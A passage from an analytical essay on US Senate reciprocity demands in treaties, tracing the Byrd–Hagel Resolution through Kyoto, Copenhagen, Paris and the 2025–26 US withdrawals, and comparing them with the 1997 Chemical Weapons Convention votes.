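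Hagel also suspected that the administration would carry out the treaty without submitting it to the Senate. The administration had asked Congress for $3.6 billion in energy tax credits and $2.7 billion for research over five years, which Eizenstat defended as good energy policy with or without Kyoto. Opponents in Congress turned to spending riders, clauses in funding bills that bar an agency from spending money on a particular purpose. In July 1998 Hagel introduced a measure that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Siege of Kyoto*, would essentially have stopped the State Department from spending money on "promoting country participation" in the protocol. After the United States signed, the Heritage Foundation's *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress* urged Congress to "extend funding restrictions to all federal agencies," which implies that some agencies already faced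 them.

Hagel's measure is hard to reconcile with a conditional offer. A senator who wanted developing countries to accept limits would normally want American diplomats to ask them to. The *Los Angeles Times* made this point, observing that Hagel had denounced Kyoto for leaving those countries out and was now working to keep them out. Hagel could reply that Kyoto was the wrong treaty for them to join. In 2001 he proposed returning to the 1992 convention and building a new agreement on it, without the Berlin Mandate's exemption.

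### The offers from Argentina and Kazakhstan

Two developing countries did offer to limit their emissions. At the next round of talks, in Buenos Aires in November 1998, Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced that his country would voluntarily take on a binding emissions target. Lobe (1998), in *U.S. Signs Protocol on Greenhouse Gases*, reported that Kazakhstan had also pledged to curb its emissions.

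The United States signed the protocol on November 12, within 24 hours of Menem's announcement. Peter Burleigh, the acting ambassador to the United Nations, signed it in New York, making the United States the 60th country to do so, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. signs Kyoto global warming treaty* (1998). Lobe wrote that the administration wanted to encourage other developing countries to follow Argentina and Kazakhstan. Byrd had advised withholding the signature until they did. Neither tactic gave China much reason to commit, since it had already refused and could see that the Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty either way.

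The administration disregarded the resolution by signing the protocol, but it kept to Clinton's own condition of October 1997, which applied only to binding obligations. In a White House statement (1998), Gore said that signing "imposes no obligations on the United States" and that the administration would not submit the protocol to the Senate without meaningful participation by key developing countries.

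The two offers changed nothing in Washington, partly because senators worried most about China and India, although Byrd had also included Argentina in his list. In a speech at Buenos Aires, preserved by the National Security Archive, an American representative praised Argentina's courage but repeated that Clinton would not submit the treaty without wider participation. The National Center for Public Policy Research opposed the treaty, and its *On-Site Report from Buenos Aires Global Warming Talks* (1998) likewise argued that the administration could have claimed victory only if enough developing nations had made concessions for the Senate to accept the treaty.

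The form of Argentina's target might also have caused trouble. Over the following year, its government worked with American advisers on a target linked to carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to economic output. If a country's economy grows by 50 percent while its emissions per dollar of output fall by 20 percent, its total emissions rise by 20 percent (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). Byrd had said that he wanted developing countries to "grow in a smart way," and such growth would arguably qualify. It would not have satisfied senators who wanted the same regulations for everyone, or those who wanted to know in advance how much a competitor could emit. The treaty never reached the Senate, so senators never had to say whether Argentina's offer had changed their minds.

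### Disagreement over the cost

Even with more offers like Argentina's, the administration would have had to meet the resolution's second test, that the treaty not seriously harm the American economy. Crow reported an estimate by David Montgomery, a vice president of Charles River Associates, that Kyoto would cost the United States about 2 percent of its gross domestic product by 2010, or about $175 billion a year. Joseph Romm, an Energy Department official, objected that Montgomery had left out international emissions trading. Eizenstat said the administration's forthcoming analysis would show only "reasonable" costs and many benefits.

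Romm's objection matters because an estimate without trading counts the whole cut as domestic, which by Byrd's figures meant eliminating nearly a third of expected emissions. Byrd did not think a cut of that size was plausible without extensive trading and joint projects. An estimate with trading depends on there being foreign sellers and rules that let Americans buy from them, and in 1998 governments had not yet written those rules. Hagel had rejected trading outright in the 1997 debate, so the administration's main way of reducing the cost would not have reassured him.

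Official figures did not necessarily settle disputes over economic harm. In 2003 the Senate debated a domestic bill by John McCain and Joseph Lieberman that would have returned American emissions to 2000 levels by 2010. Industry groups cited a projection by the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, that the bill would raise electricity prices by 46 percent and gasoline prices by 40 cents a gallon. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, cited the same agency and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to support his claim that the bill would have minimal effects on fuel prices. The sponsors had by then dropped a stricter second stage, which may explain part of the difference. Both claims appear in the Congressional Record (2003). The 1997 resolution did not define serious harm, so senators could choose the estimate that supported their vote.

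### Bush's letter and the treaty's entry into force

During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush opposed Kyoto but promised legislation to control carbon dioxide and three other pollutants at home. On March 6, 2001, four Republican senators, including Hagel, wrote to ask where his administration stood on both. In his reply a week later, *Text of a Letter from the President* (White House, 2001), Bush said he opposed the protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world," including China and India, and "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy." These objections repeated the resolution's two tests in nearly the same words. He also cited the 95–0 vote as evidence of a "clear consensus" that the protocol was unfair and ineffective.

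Bush did not explain what the 80 percent measured. The figure fits population much better than emissions, since Eizenstat had told senators in 1998 that the industrialized world still emitted more than 70 percent of greenhouse gases. Bush's use of the vote was also misleading, because senators had voted more than four months before the Kyoto agreement existed and, as Byrd pointed out in May 2001, the Senate never voted on the protocol itself.

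The rest of the letter casts doubt on how much the exemption mattered to the decision, because it raises objections that would have remained even if China had accepted a limit. Bush withdrew his campaign promise and said that the government should not require power plants to cut carbon dioxide. He cited a Department of Energy report finding that carbon dioxide caps would cause a larger shift from coal to natural gas and significantly higher electricity prices. He also mentioned California's energy shortages and the incomplete state of climate science.

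*Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon, 2001) reports that Bush announced on March 28 that the United States would not implement the protocol. Several world leaders reacted with "shock and dismay," in the words of a 2002 article by Lisowski that Hovi and colleagues cite. According to the Congressional Record, Hagel told the Senate in May that Bush had "merely stated the obvious," because the Senate would never have approved the treaty and the Clinton administration had known it.

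The protocol could take effect without the United States if at least 55 countries ratified it, representing at least 55 percent of the carbon emissions of the Annex I Parties. A German participant interviewed by Hovi and colleagues said the Europeans had not wanted to rule out going ahead without the Americans. After 2001 they worked hard to persuade Russia to ratify, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

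### Did the resolution keep the United States out?

Some evidence suggests that the vote contributed to the American rejection of Kyoto. The Senate's vote gave negotiators a warning before Kyoto, Clinton withheld the treaty from the Senate because it lacked developing-country participation, and Bush cited the vote when he rejected the treaty. A former American official told Hovi and colleagues that the administration did not submit the treaty because "we knew it was going to be shredded."

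But even if senators had not announced their views in advance through the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, Kyoto would probably have lacked the 67 votes that the Constitution required in a full Senate. In its first vote on climate legislation, on October 30, 2003, the Senate defeated the McCain–Lieberman bill, which was much milder than Kyoto, by 55 to 43, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003). A treaty would have needed 66 of those 98 votes, 23 more than the bill received.

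This was a later Senate, and the bill did nothing about other countries' emissions, so the result cannot show how a treaty with limits for China would have fared. George Voinovich, an Ohio Republican, complained during the debate that Kyoto exempted China, India, Brazil and South Korea. He also called any carbon cap "lethal to our economy", so it is hard to know whether limits for China would have won his vote.

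The Clinton administration's behavior is also difficult to explain if the resolution controlled policy. An administration trying to pass the Senate's tests would have kept the 1990 target and refused to sign without commitments from developing countries. The Clinton administration instead accepted a deeper cut and signed. To explain this, Hovi and colleagues started from the political scientist Robert Putnam's theory of two-level games, in which negotiators must reach agreement with foreign governments and then win approval at home. A country's "win-set" is the range of agreements its legislature would approve. Negotiators should consider only agreements inside every country's win-set, but Kyoto was outside the American one.

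In 2007 and 2008, the researchers interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about three possible explanations. The first was that foreign delegations thought the Senate was bluffing. The second was that the Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. The third was that Clinton and Gore had given up on the Senate before Kyoto and mainly wanted to look climate-friendly.

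The interviewees gave little support to the idea that the Europeans were willing to lose the United States. Several pointed out that most delegations at Kyoto thought a treaty without the Americans would not be worth much, and that the Europeans had made large concessions to keep them in. The interviewees gave more support to the idea that the Senate vote had been taken for a bluff. One German said most delegations wrongly believed the president could override the Senate. Another recalled the attitude that parliaments "pass resolutions all the time" without governments paying attention. Others doubted that anyone could have misunderstood a unanimous vote.

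The suggestion that Clinton and Gore had given up received the most support and the most criticism. An American interviewee said that Clinton would benefit politically because Congress would get the blame, and that the administration had "no strategy" for getting the treaty through the Senate. Critics answered that both men cared about climate change and that the administration kept trying to negotiate a version the Senate could approve. Moreover, if Clinton had wanted to blame Republican senators, he could have submitted the treaty and made them vote it down. One German suggested that the Monica Lewinsky scandal had made it hard for him to approach the Senate.

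These interviews took place about ten years after the events, when everyone knew the outcome. The researchers interviewed no one from a developing country, so they have no direct evidence of how those governments understood the resolution. Hovi and colleagues probably overstate the opposition when they write that the administration would have had to change the minds of at least 67 senators. That treats every yes vote as a vote against Kyoto, but Kerry, Lieberman and Murray voted yes and wanted a treaty.

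One German interviewee called the resolution "clearly a bargaining chip" and said that the Americans had used it to press for flexibility. The Europeans agreed to emissions trading, but they could not commit China to limits. The resolution therefore probably helped make the treaty cheaper for the United States, but it did not bring in the developing countries whose commitments it demanded. After the United States left, the treaty still contained the concessions the Europeans had made to keep the Americans in.

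Other research gives more weight to the presidents' own preferences. Harrison's *The road not taken* (2007), as Hovi and colleagues summarize it, argues that ratification depends on factors such as an administration's normative commitment and the country's institutions. This fits the fact that Clinton signed the treaty and kept negotiating, while Bush, facing the same resolution, abandoned it. The Senate's vote therefore does little to explain why Bush rejected the treaty outright, though it helps explain why Clinton never submitted it for ratification.

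### Byrd on the use of his resolution

Byrd often disputed others' readings of his resolution over the next few years. In May 2001 he agreed that Kyoto did not comply with it, but warned that by abandoning the negotiations the administration was throwing out the baby with the bath water, according to the Congressional Record. He wanted American negotiators to return with a proposal for binding limits, starting at an achievable level and tightening over time. In June he rejected the description of the resolution as a "fatal blow" to the treaty. He argued in the Congressional Record that the fatal blow would have come if the Senate had stayed silent, received an unacceptable treaty and rejected it.

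By October 2003 Byrd was angrier. He told the Senate that the Bush administration had used the resolution "as cover to simply walk away from the table," and that a row of empty chairs would represent the country better in the talks. He said the administration's negotiators appeared to have formed an alliance with large emitters in the developing world to oppose any discussion of binding limits for those countries. He called this a logical result of the administration's policy, since the United States could not impose binding commitments on China while refusing them itself. If he was right, the administration was helping to prevent the developing-country commitments whose absence it cited as a reason for rejecting Kyoto.

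Harkin said in the same debate that the Senate had passed three resolutions in the previous two years urging the United States to lead on climate change and return to the international process. They had no more legal force than the 1997 resolution, and Harkin complained that the country remained inactive. The 1997 resolution had more effect partly because the Constitution lets thirty-four senators block a treaty but doesn't let the Senate make a president negotiate one, and partly because it supported what the administration wanted to do.

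Byrd voted against the bill that day, alongside Inhofe, which was awkward for his argument. He had praised McCain and Lieberman, said he needed no more scientific evidence, and accepted that the Senate had little choice but to consider "modest mandatory approaches" at home. He also objected that the bill had not gone through committee.

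## China, the developing countries and the condition after Kyoto

Developing countries also brought a reciprocity condition to Kyoto. They would not accept limits on their emissions until the industrialized countries had cut theirs. Most of them negotiated through the Group of 77, a bloc of more than a hundred countries that usually spoke jointly with China. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997) covers the dispute day by day.

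One of the developing countries' arguments concerned past emissions. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted stays in the air for centuries, so the warming of the 1990s came largely from coal and oil that rich countries had already burned. Tanzania, speaking for the group, argued that the industrialized countries had to act first because of the long delay between emissions and their effects. Brazil wanted a formula based on this argument that would set targets according to each country's contribution to the rise in global temperature. The delegates referred the proposal to their scientific advisers.

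Emissions per person were also very unequal. In 1997 the average American accounted for about 20 tons of carbon dioxide a year, the average Chinese for less than 3 and the average Indian for about 1. Limits based on current emissions would preserve much of this gap, and emissions trading would give it a monetary value. India therefore wanted governments to agree on a fair allocation of allowances before trading began. If everyone had received an allowance of 4 tons, India could have sold 3 tons per person, while the United States would have had to buy 16 per person. The American delegation said India's proposal would make the system unworkable.

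Developing countries also said that economic growth was their highest priority and that emissions would rise with it. They cited the 1992 convention, under which rich countries were to take the lead and pay for much of the poorer countries' work. China complained that a lack of money was holding back even its existing commitments. By December 1997 the Global Environment Facility, the convention's funding body, had supported 85 climate projects for 114 countries at a cost of $63 million, or just over $500,000 per country.

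### Two conditions that blocked each other

The Senate wanted developing countries to accept limits in the same compliance period as the United States, but developing countries wanted to see results from the United States and others before discussing limits at all. A Brazilian delegate summed up one developed country's position as "if you don't deliver, we won't deliver," and replied, "until you deliver, we don't discuss." No order of events could satisfy both the Senate and the developing countries. Even two countries that would each gain from joint restraint would do nothing if each waited for the other.

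Both sides had reasons for the order in which they wanted countries to act. Most industrialized countries were missing the aim they had accepted in 1992, so developing countries had little evidence that a new promise would be kept. But if the United States went first, it would bear the cost for a decade before learning whether China would follow, and by then China would have built the inefficient power stations that Byrd worried about.

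On December 5, New Zealand proposed a solution it called double conditionality. Developing countries, except the poorest, would agree early to binding limits for the period after 2014. If the industrialized countries failed to meet their Kyoto targets, those limits would lapse. Rich countries would have an assurance to show their voters, and developing countries would not have to act until they had seen results. The United States, Canada, Japan and several others supported the idea.

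Depledge counted 46 speeches on New Zealand's proposal, and most developing countries that spoke were strongly opposed. The Group of 77's spokesman ended with the word "no," and the group refused even to join a working party on the proposal. This refusal is harder to defend than the original demand, because New Zealand had offered protection against the failure that developing countries feared. However, the plan would not have met the Senate's condition, because the developing countries' limits would have started after Kyoto's first compliance period ended in 2012.

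### The deleted article on voluntary commitments

The draft protocol also contained an article that would have let a developing country volunteer for an emissions limit. Small island states, the European Union and the United States had all proposed versions of it. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, wrote his own text and tested it with a group of governments in Tokyo in September 1997. Volunteers could have chosen a different schedule and level from the industrialized countries. The American delegation suggested targets that allowed emissions to grow, and pointed out that volunteers could earn money and gain technology through emissions trading.

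By then many developing countries suspected that a voluntary limit would not stay voluntary. The United States had proposed that governments adopt binding limits for every country by 2005, and in October Clinton had asked for meaningful participation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Group of 77 then took every opportunity to distance itself from anything resembling a new commitment. At the October talks in Bonn, the European Union named Mexico and South Korea as possible volunteers, and both objected to being singled out. At Kyoto even Samoa's ambassador, speaking for the island states, said that others had used their original proposal in ways they never intended. The American demand seems to have made a voluntary offer harder to get.

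The article came up for decision during the all-night session that ended on December 11. China argued that the commitments were voluntary only in name, since they would still fix a level of emissions. India objected to creating a new category of countries, and Uganda predicted that such limits would not remain voluntary. Depledge counted 14 speakers broadly against the article and 13 broadly in favor, one of whom spoke for 36 countries. Estrada ruled that there was no consensus and deleted the article.

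The opponents included Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Venezuela, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which depended on oil exports and, like the American coal railroads, stood to lose from limits on anyone's emissions. Bangladesh and Gambia had no such interest but took the same side. The Group of 77's "you first" position therefore had the same weakness as the Senate's 95 votes, because both supporters and opponents of a treaty could agree with it.

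Argentina tried to reopen the question at about 8:15 that morning and failed, a year before it and Kazakhstan offered limits anyway.

### What happened to emissions

The resolution's supporters were right about where emissions were heading. In 1997 senators put the developing countries' share of the world total at about 40 percent, and the resolution's text included a forecast that their emissions could pass those of the industrialized countries as early as 2015. This happened in 2005, according to figures from the government's energy statistics agency cited by the Heritage Foundation analyst Ben Lieberman in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* (2009). China's carbon dioxide emissions passed those of the United States in about 2006. China now produces nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and the United States about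 an eighth. The countries that the resolution called Developing Country Parties together produce about two-thirds.

Emissions growth in developing countries mattered in 1997 because it could quickly offset cuts by industrialized countries. If the world emitted 100 units, 60 of them from industrialized countries, a 5 percent cut by those countries would save 3 units. Developing countries would offset that by increasing their 40 units by 7.5 percent, which a fast-growing economy can do in a year or two. Unless industry moved abroad, total emissions would still be 3 units lower than they would have been without the cut, so it does not follow that growth in the developing world would make American cuts "moot," as Ben Lieberman concluded.

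Some of the developing countries' arguments have held up better than others. The average Chinese now emits more than the average European, though still much less than the average American, so China can no longer cite low emissions per person as it did in 1997. India still can, at about 2 tons per person. The United States also remains the largest emitter in total since industrialization. Putting South Korea, China, India and Gambia in a single category was already hard to justify at Kyoto, and China's growth has made it much harder.

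### Bali and Copenhagen

Negotiations on a successor to Kyoto began in Bali in December 2007. The Bush administration objected to specific targets for industrialized countries and argued that developing countries had to make commitments too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, the Americans backed down after a delegate from Papua New Guinea told them to "get out of the way" if they would not lead. The parties agreed to draft a new agreement by 2009.

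By the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, the largest developing countries had begun to offer numerical targets. China said that by 2020 it would emit 40 to 45 percent less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output than in 2005, and India offered a cut of 20 to 25 percent. These were limits on carbon intensity, like the target Argentina had worked on ten years earlier. If China's economy tripled over those 15 years, its emissions could still rise by 65 to 80 percent (3 × 0.55 = 1.65 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8). Like Argentina's target, these targets might have satisfied Byrd but not the stricter senators.

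President Obama offered to cut American emissions by about 17 percent from their 2005 level by 2020, provided that Congress passed the necessary law. The House had approved a bill with that target in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The American promise therefore depended on the same chamber that had blocked Kyoto.

Ben Lieberman urged Obama to follow the Byrd–Hagel Resolution at Copenhagen, calling it "still U.S. policy." The resolution had no legal force, though it did cover later negotiations. His main argument was that China and India must not be exempt. But he also cited a Heritage estimate that the House bill would reduce national output by $393 billion a year, and argued that any treaty strict enough to reduce emissions would need similar targets and so "would certainly violate Byrd-Hagel." On this reading, any effective treaty would fail the resolution's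 test of serious economic harm, whatever China agreed to. Since he also thought global warming was looking like less of a problem than people had believed, his demand that China join could only serve to block a treaty.

One of his complaints supported the developing countries' position. He pointed out that emissions had risen in many of the rich countries that had joined Kyoto, and developing countries had given the same reason for refusing to take on commitments next.

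The conference did not produce a treaty, but Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political accord under which both industrialized and developing countries would list what they planned to do. China resisted outside verification of measures it was paying for itself, and agreed only to "international consultations and analysis." Several countries objected to the accord, so the conference merely took note of it. Still, the large developing countries had now put figures in the same document as the United States, a step they had refused to discuss at Kyoto.

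### The announcement of November 2014

Obama and President Xi Jinping announced their next targets together in Beijing in November 2014. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and would try to reach the peak earlier. It would also raise the non-fossil share of its energy to about 20 percent by 2030.

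The announcement was the closest China had yet come to what the Senate had asked for, because it set a date for China's emissions to peak, and a peak is a kind of limit. However, China did not say how high the peak would be, the two countries' target dates were five years apart, and neither target was legally binding. Mitch McConnell, who had spoken for the strict reading in 1997 and was about to become majority leader, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years.

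McConnell had a point about the missing ceiling, which left room for the kind of easily reached limit that Kyl had warned about in 1997. But he overstated it, because China could not meet the energy target by waiting. The White House estimated that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, almost as much as the total US generating capacity at the time. China reached 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2024, although it kept building coal plants and its emissions rose by about a fifth over the decade.

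### Paris and the Senate

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 ended the strict division between industrialized countries with targets and developing countries without them. Every party must submit a target for its own emissions every five years and report on its progress. The agreement does not oblige any party to achieve its target.

The American negotiators needed the targets to be non-binding. The Foreign Relations Committee's 1992 statement called for a Senate vote on targets and timetables, and Obama had no chance of getting 67 votes. If the targets were not binding, his lawyers could argue that he was free to join by executive agreement. On the final day of the Paris talks, the Americans found that the draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts. John Kerry, by then secretary of state, insisted on "should," and the French hosts treated the change as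 a correction. Obama formally joined in September 2016, alongside Xi.

Critics replied that Paris contained targets and timetables, binding or not, and that Obama had bypassed the Senate. They had a reasonable case under the committee's 1992 statement. The Byrd–Hagel Resolution gave them less support, because its test for developing countries covered only compulsory commitments, and Paris did not require any particular cut. The Senate's demand had therefore helped to produce a treaty in which China and India had targets, but no country was required to meet its target.

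### Two exits from Paris and one from the convention

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He complained that China could go on increasing its emissions for 13 years and said the agreement would cost American jobs. A country could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year. The U.S. withdrawal took effect on November 4, 2020, and President Biden brought the country back on February 19, 2021, according to the 21st Century Chronicle.

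On January 27, 2025, a week into his second term, Trump again gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. This time only the one-year wait applied, so the United States left on January 27, 2026, the date given in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). On January 7, 2026, the White House announced that the country would also leave 66 international organizations and treaties that it considered "contrary to the interests of the United States," including the 1992 climate convention, according to AFP's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback* (2026). The administration gave formal notice of withdrawal from the convention on February 27, 2026, and it will take effect on February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

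Byrd and Hagel never asked for the United States to leave the UN climate convention. They took American membership for granted in their resolution, and in 2001 Hagel wanted to build a new agreement on the convention. The convention sets no binding limit on American emissions, so complaints about China's exemption from binding limits do not explain Trump's decision to leave it. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but Trump gave notice of withdrawal without asking for a vote.

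The United States was officially absent from the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. *US Democrats bring hope of climate comeback to COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers and governors attended anyway, after their party's victories in the congressional elections, and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility." That will require a willing president, and it will become harder after February 2027, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough.

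### Did China's pledges meet the demand?

China's pledges became steadily stricter between 2009 and 2025. In 2020 Xi promised that emissions would peak before 2030 and that China would be carbon neutral before 2060. In September 2025 he announced China's first absolute cut, of 7 to 10 percent below the peak by 2035. American policy, by contrast, reversed in 2017, 2021 and 2025, each time after a change of president. When China announced the cut, the United States had already given notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. This suggests that China's behavior had little influence on whether the United States took part.

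This does not show that the senators of 1997 were insincere. Few of them were still in office when Trump made his decisions, which are not evidence of what Byrd would have done. The Senate never voted on Copenhagen or Paris, so nobody knows how many senators would have changed their votes because China had made an offer. Obama and Biden both acted while China's pledges were weaker than the resolution had demanded.

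Defenders of the demand can also argue that China never met it. China chose its own targets, faces no penalty for missing them and has still not said at what level its emissions will peak, so its 2035 cut has no fixed starting point. The combined pledges of all countries are also weak. In *UN projections say world is losing ground*, Borenstein (2026) reports a UN estimate that the world will warm by 2.6 degrees Celsius by 2100 if every country keeps its promises, compared with 2.8 degrees on the current path.

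This argument is correct on the resolution's wording, because China has not accepted a binding limit in any treaty. But the United States has not accepted one either, and a government that wanted a better offer would have said what it needed. Trump said in 2017 that he was willing to negotiate a fairer deal, but his administration never proposed a ceiling or a date for China that would have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement. By 2025 the old complaint about free riding also applied to the United States. According to the same UN report, American emissions rose by 133 million tons that year, about 70 percent of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions grew. The other large economies, including China, either cut their emissions or slowed the growth in them.

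## Two treaties the Senate approved despite such demands: chemical weapons and refrigerant gases

On April 24, 1997, three months before the Byrd–Hagel vote, the same Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Some senators wanted the United States to wait for Russia and for several hostile governments to join first, but the Senate rejected both demands. In September 2022, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of refrigerant gases, even though China could start its cuts a decade later than the United States.

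### The conditions on Russia and the "rogue states"

The Chemical Weapons Convention had a bipartisan history. Clinton (1997) noted in *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Reagan administration had initiated it and the George H. W. Bush administration had completed and signed it. Senate approval was still uncertain. Majority Leader Trent Lott cancelled a vote in September 1996 at the Clinton administration's request and later told the Senate that the treaty would probably have failed, according to the Congressional Record. By April 1997, 74 countries had ratified it, and it would take effect on April 29 with or without the United States.

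Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had drafted a resolution of ratification with 33 conditions. Senators and the administration agreed on 28 of them. Joseph Biden of Delaware, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to strike the other five, and he needed only a simple majority each time.

Two of the five conditions made American membership depend on what other countries did. Condition 29 required the president to certify, before completing ratification, that Russia had ratified the convention, made reasonable progress on a 1990 agreement with the United States to destroy chemical weapons, settled American doubts about the data it had supplied under a 1989 agreement, and committed itself to giving up chemical weapons. Condition 30 required ratification by every country that the United States believed had an offensive chemical weapons program,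 including China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran and Iraq, and by other state sponsors of terrorism.

Jon Kyl of Arizona argued that a ban could hardly be global without Russia, which held 60 to 70 percent of the world's chemical weapons. If Russia stayed out, he said, inspectors would mostly check American stocks, and the United States would pay a quarter of the cost of verifying its own compliance. He also doubted Russia's honesty. It had declared 40,000 tons of chemical agents, but press reports said American military intelligence thought the total could be as high as 75,000. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed that his country was developing new nerve agents whose ingredients could pass for farm chemicals.

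Helms thought the 1990 agreement mattered more than the new convention. If Russia honored the agreement, he said, the two countries would eliminate 99 percent of the world's chemical weapons. It would also have sent American inspectors to Russian sites, whereas the convention relied on an international staff. A recent precedent supported Helms and James Inhofe of Oklahoma. When the Senate debated START II, a nuclear arms treaty, supporters had said that Russia was waiting for the United States to act. More than 15 months after the Senate approved the treaty, Russia still had not approved it.

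Supporters of the convention agreed Russia's stockpile was the most important, but thought waiting would make Russia less likely to join. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who was a leading supporter of the treaty, said condition 29 would let hard-liners in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, decide whether the United States became a member, and give them an excuse to hold out. According to the Congressional Record, Mirzayanov had written to Lugar that American ratification was "crucial to securing action on the treaty in Moscow," because the Russian government did not want the United States to dominate the new organization that would run the inspections. Lugar also pointed out that the 1990 agreement would have let each country keep 5,000 tons of chemical weapons, while the convention allowed none.

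In July 1996 Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, had written to Vice President Gore proposing to link the two countries' ratifications. He warned that Russia would find it harder to ratify the convention if it took effect without Russia. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, compared condition 29 to Alphonse and Gaston, the comic-strip characters who each insist that the other go through the door first. He said that if Russia adopted the same rule, neither country would ever get in. Developing countries and the Senate reached the same kind of deadlock over Kyoto in 1997.

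Condition 30 was harder to defend because it gave a veto to each of several governments that had little wish to cooperate. Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas argued that if every country with chemical weapons belonged to the treaty, the United States would at least have some way to punish those that cheated. Lugar had said the day before that the negotiators expected such countries to stay out and had written trade penalties for them into the treaty. Colin Powell, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that rejecting the treaty because rogue nations were outside it was like refusing to join NATO because Russia wasn't a member.

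Some senators who wanted these conditions would have supported the treaty if they got them. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, said that he sincerely intended to vote for it as long as the resolution kept such conditions, according to the Congressional Record (1997). Inhofe said he would not want to ratify unless the rogue nations did, but added that he would not trust them even then. Condition 32, also disputed, would have required the treaty's members to renegotiate two articles that critics feared Iran could use to obtain chemical technology once it joined. Opponents were therefore treating Iran's membership as a danger even though they demanded it in another condition. Biden concluded that they were against the treaty whether or not these countries belonged to it, which was unfair to Grams but fits what Inhofe said.

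### The votes of April 24, 1997

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the condition on rogue states | 71 | 29 |
| Remove the condition on Russia | 66 | 34 |
| Approve the treaty | 74 | 26 |

The Senate also removed the other three disputed conditions. Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* lists only the 28 agreed conditions in the final resolution. All 45 Democrats voted for the treaty, as did 29 Republicans, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997).

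Thirty-four senators voted to keep the condition on Russia, and if all of them had then voted against the convention, it would have failed by one vote. But only 26 senators opposed it, so at least eight of the 34 voted to join without waiting for Russia. Michael Enzi of Wyoming was one of them, and so was Lott, who had voted to keep both conditions. Lott said he had doubts about verification but thought the United States would be "marginally better off" inside the treaty. He also said that two presidents had committed themselves to it and that senior military commanders believed it would make American troops safer.

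The chemical weapons votes separated senators who preferred that Russia join first from those who opposed joining unless it did. The July resolution on climate never put senators to this test, because they had no finished treaty to vote on.

Byrd and Hagel both voted to remove the two conditions and to approve the chemical weapons treaty, so in April neither believed that the United States should always wait for its rivals. Lott accepted that treaty without Russia, but in July he took the strictest view of what developing countries had to do about their emissions. The difference between the chemical weapons and climate treaties must have mattered more to these senators than any general principle about reciprocity.

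### Why waiting for Russia would have been costly

The fixed date put pressure on the Senate. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Spring, 1997), dismisses the deadline as "artificial" and the administration's own invention. Helms had complained to Clinton in 1996 that American diplomats were urging other countries to ratify before the Senate had expressed its views. These complaints had some basis, because the convention took effect automatically 180 days after the 65th country ratified. But by April 1997 the Senate could no longer delay the treaty. It could only keep the United States out, which meant no American inspectors and, for at least a year, no seat on the council that would settle the detailed rules.

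Staying out would also have hurt American exporters. From April 29, buyers in countries outside the convention, including American companies if the United States did not join, would need to provide certificates for some chemicals. After three years, members would stop trading certain chemicals with nonmembers. American negotiators had asked for these penalties to put pressure on rogue states. Chemical manufacturers warned that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales, according to the Congressional Record, and one senator put the figure as high as $600 million.

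Finally, the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress had ordered the existing stockpile destroyed, and by 1997 the legal deadline was the end of 2004. Kyl, who opposed the treaty, agreed that this would happen with or without it. The convention's deadline was April 29, 2007, and one of the 28 agreed conditions allowed that date to replace the earlier one, so joining gave the army more time. The commitment to destroy the stockpile was an unconditional floor, meaning something a party does regardless of what others do. Staying out of the treaty therefore could not preserve an American stockpile to bargain with or to match Russia's.

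A trade penalty can make it worthwhile for a country to join a treaty even if its main rival stays out. With the invented numbers used earlier for emissions, restraint costs a country 4 and brings it a benefit of 3, so it loses 1 by acting alone. If staying out of the treaty would cost it 2 in lost trade, it ends up at −1 if it joins and −2 if it does not, so it should join. In general, joining is worthwhile whenever the cost of restraint, *c*, is less than its benefit to the country, *b*, plus the trade penalty, *p*. If domestic law already requires the restraint, the country bears that cost and receives that benefit either way, so the treaty only has to be worth more than the inspections and paperwork it adds.

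### Conditions on staying in the treaty

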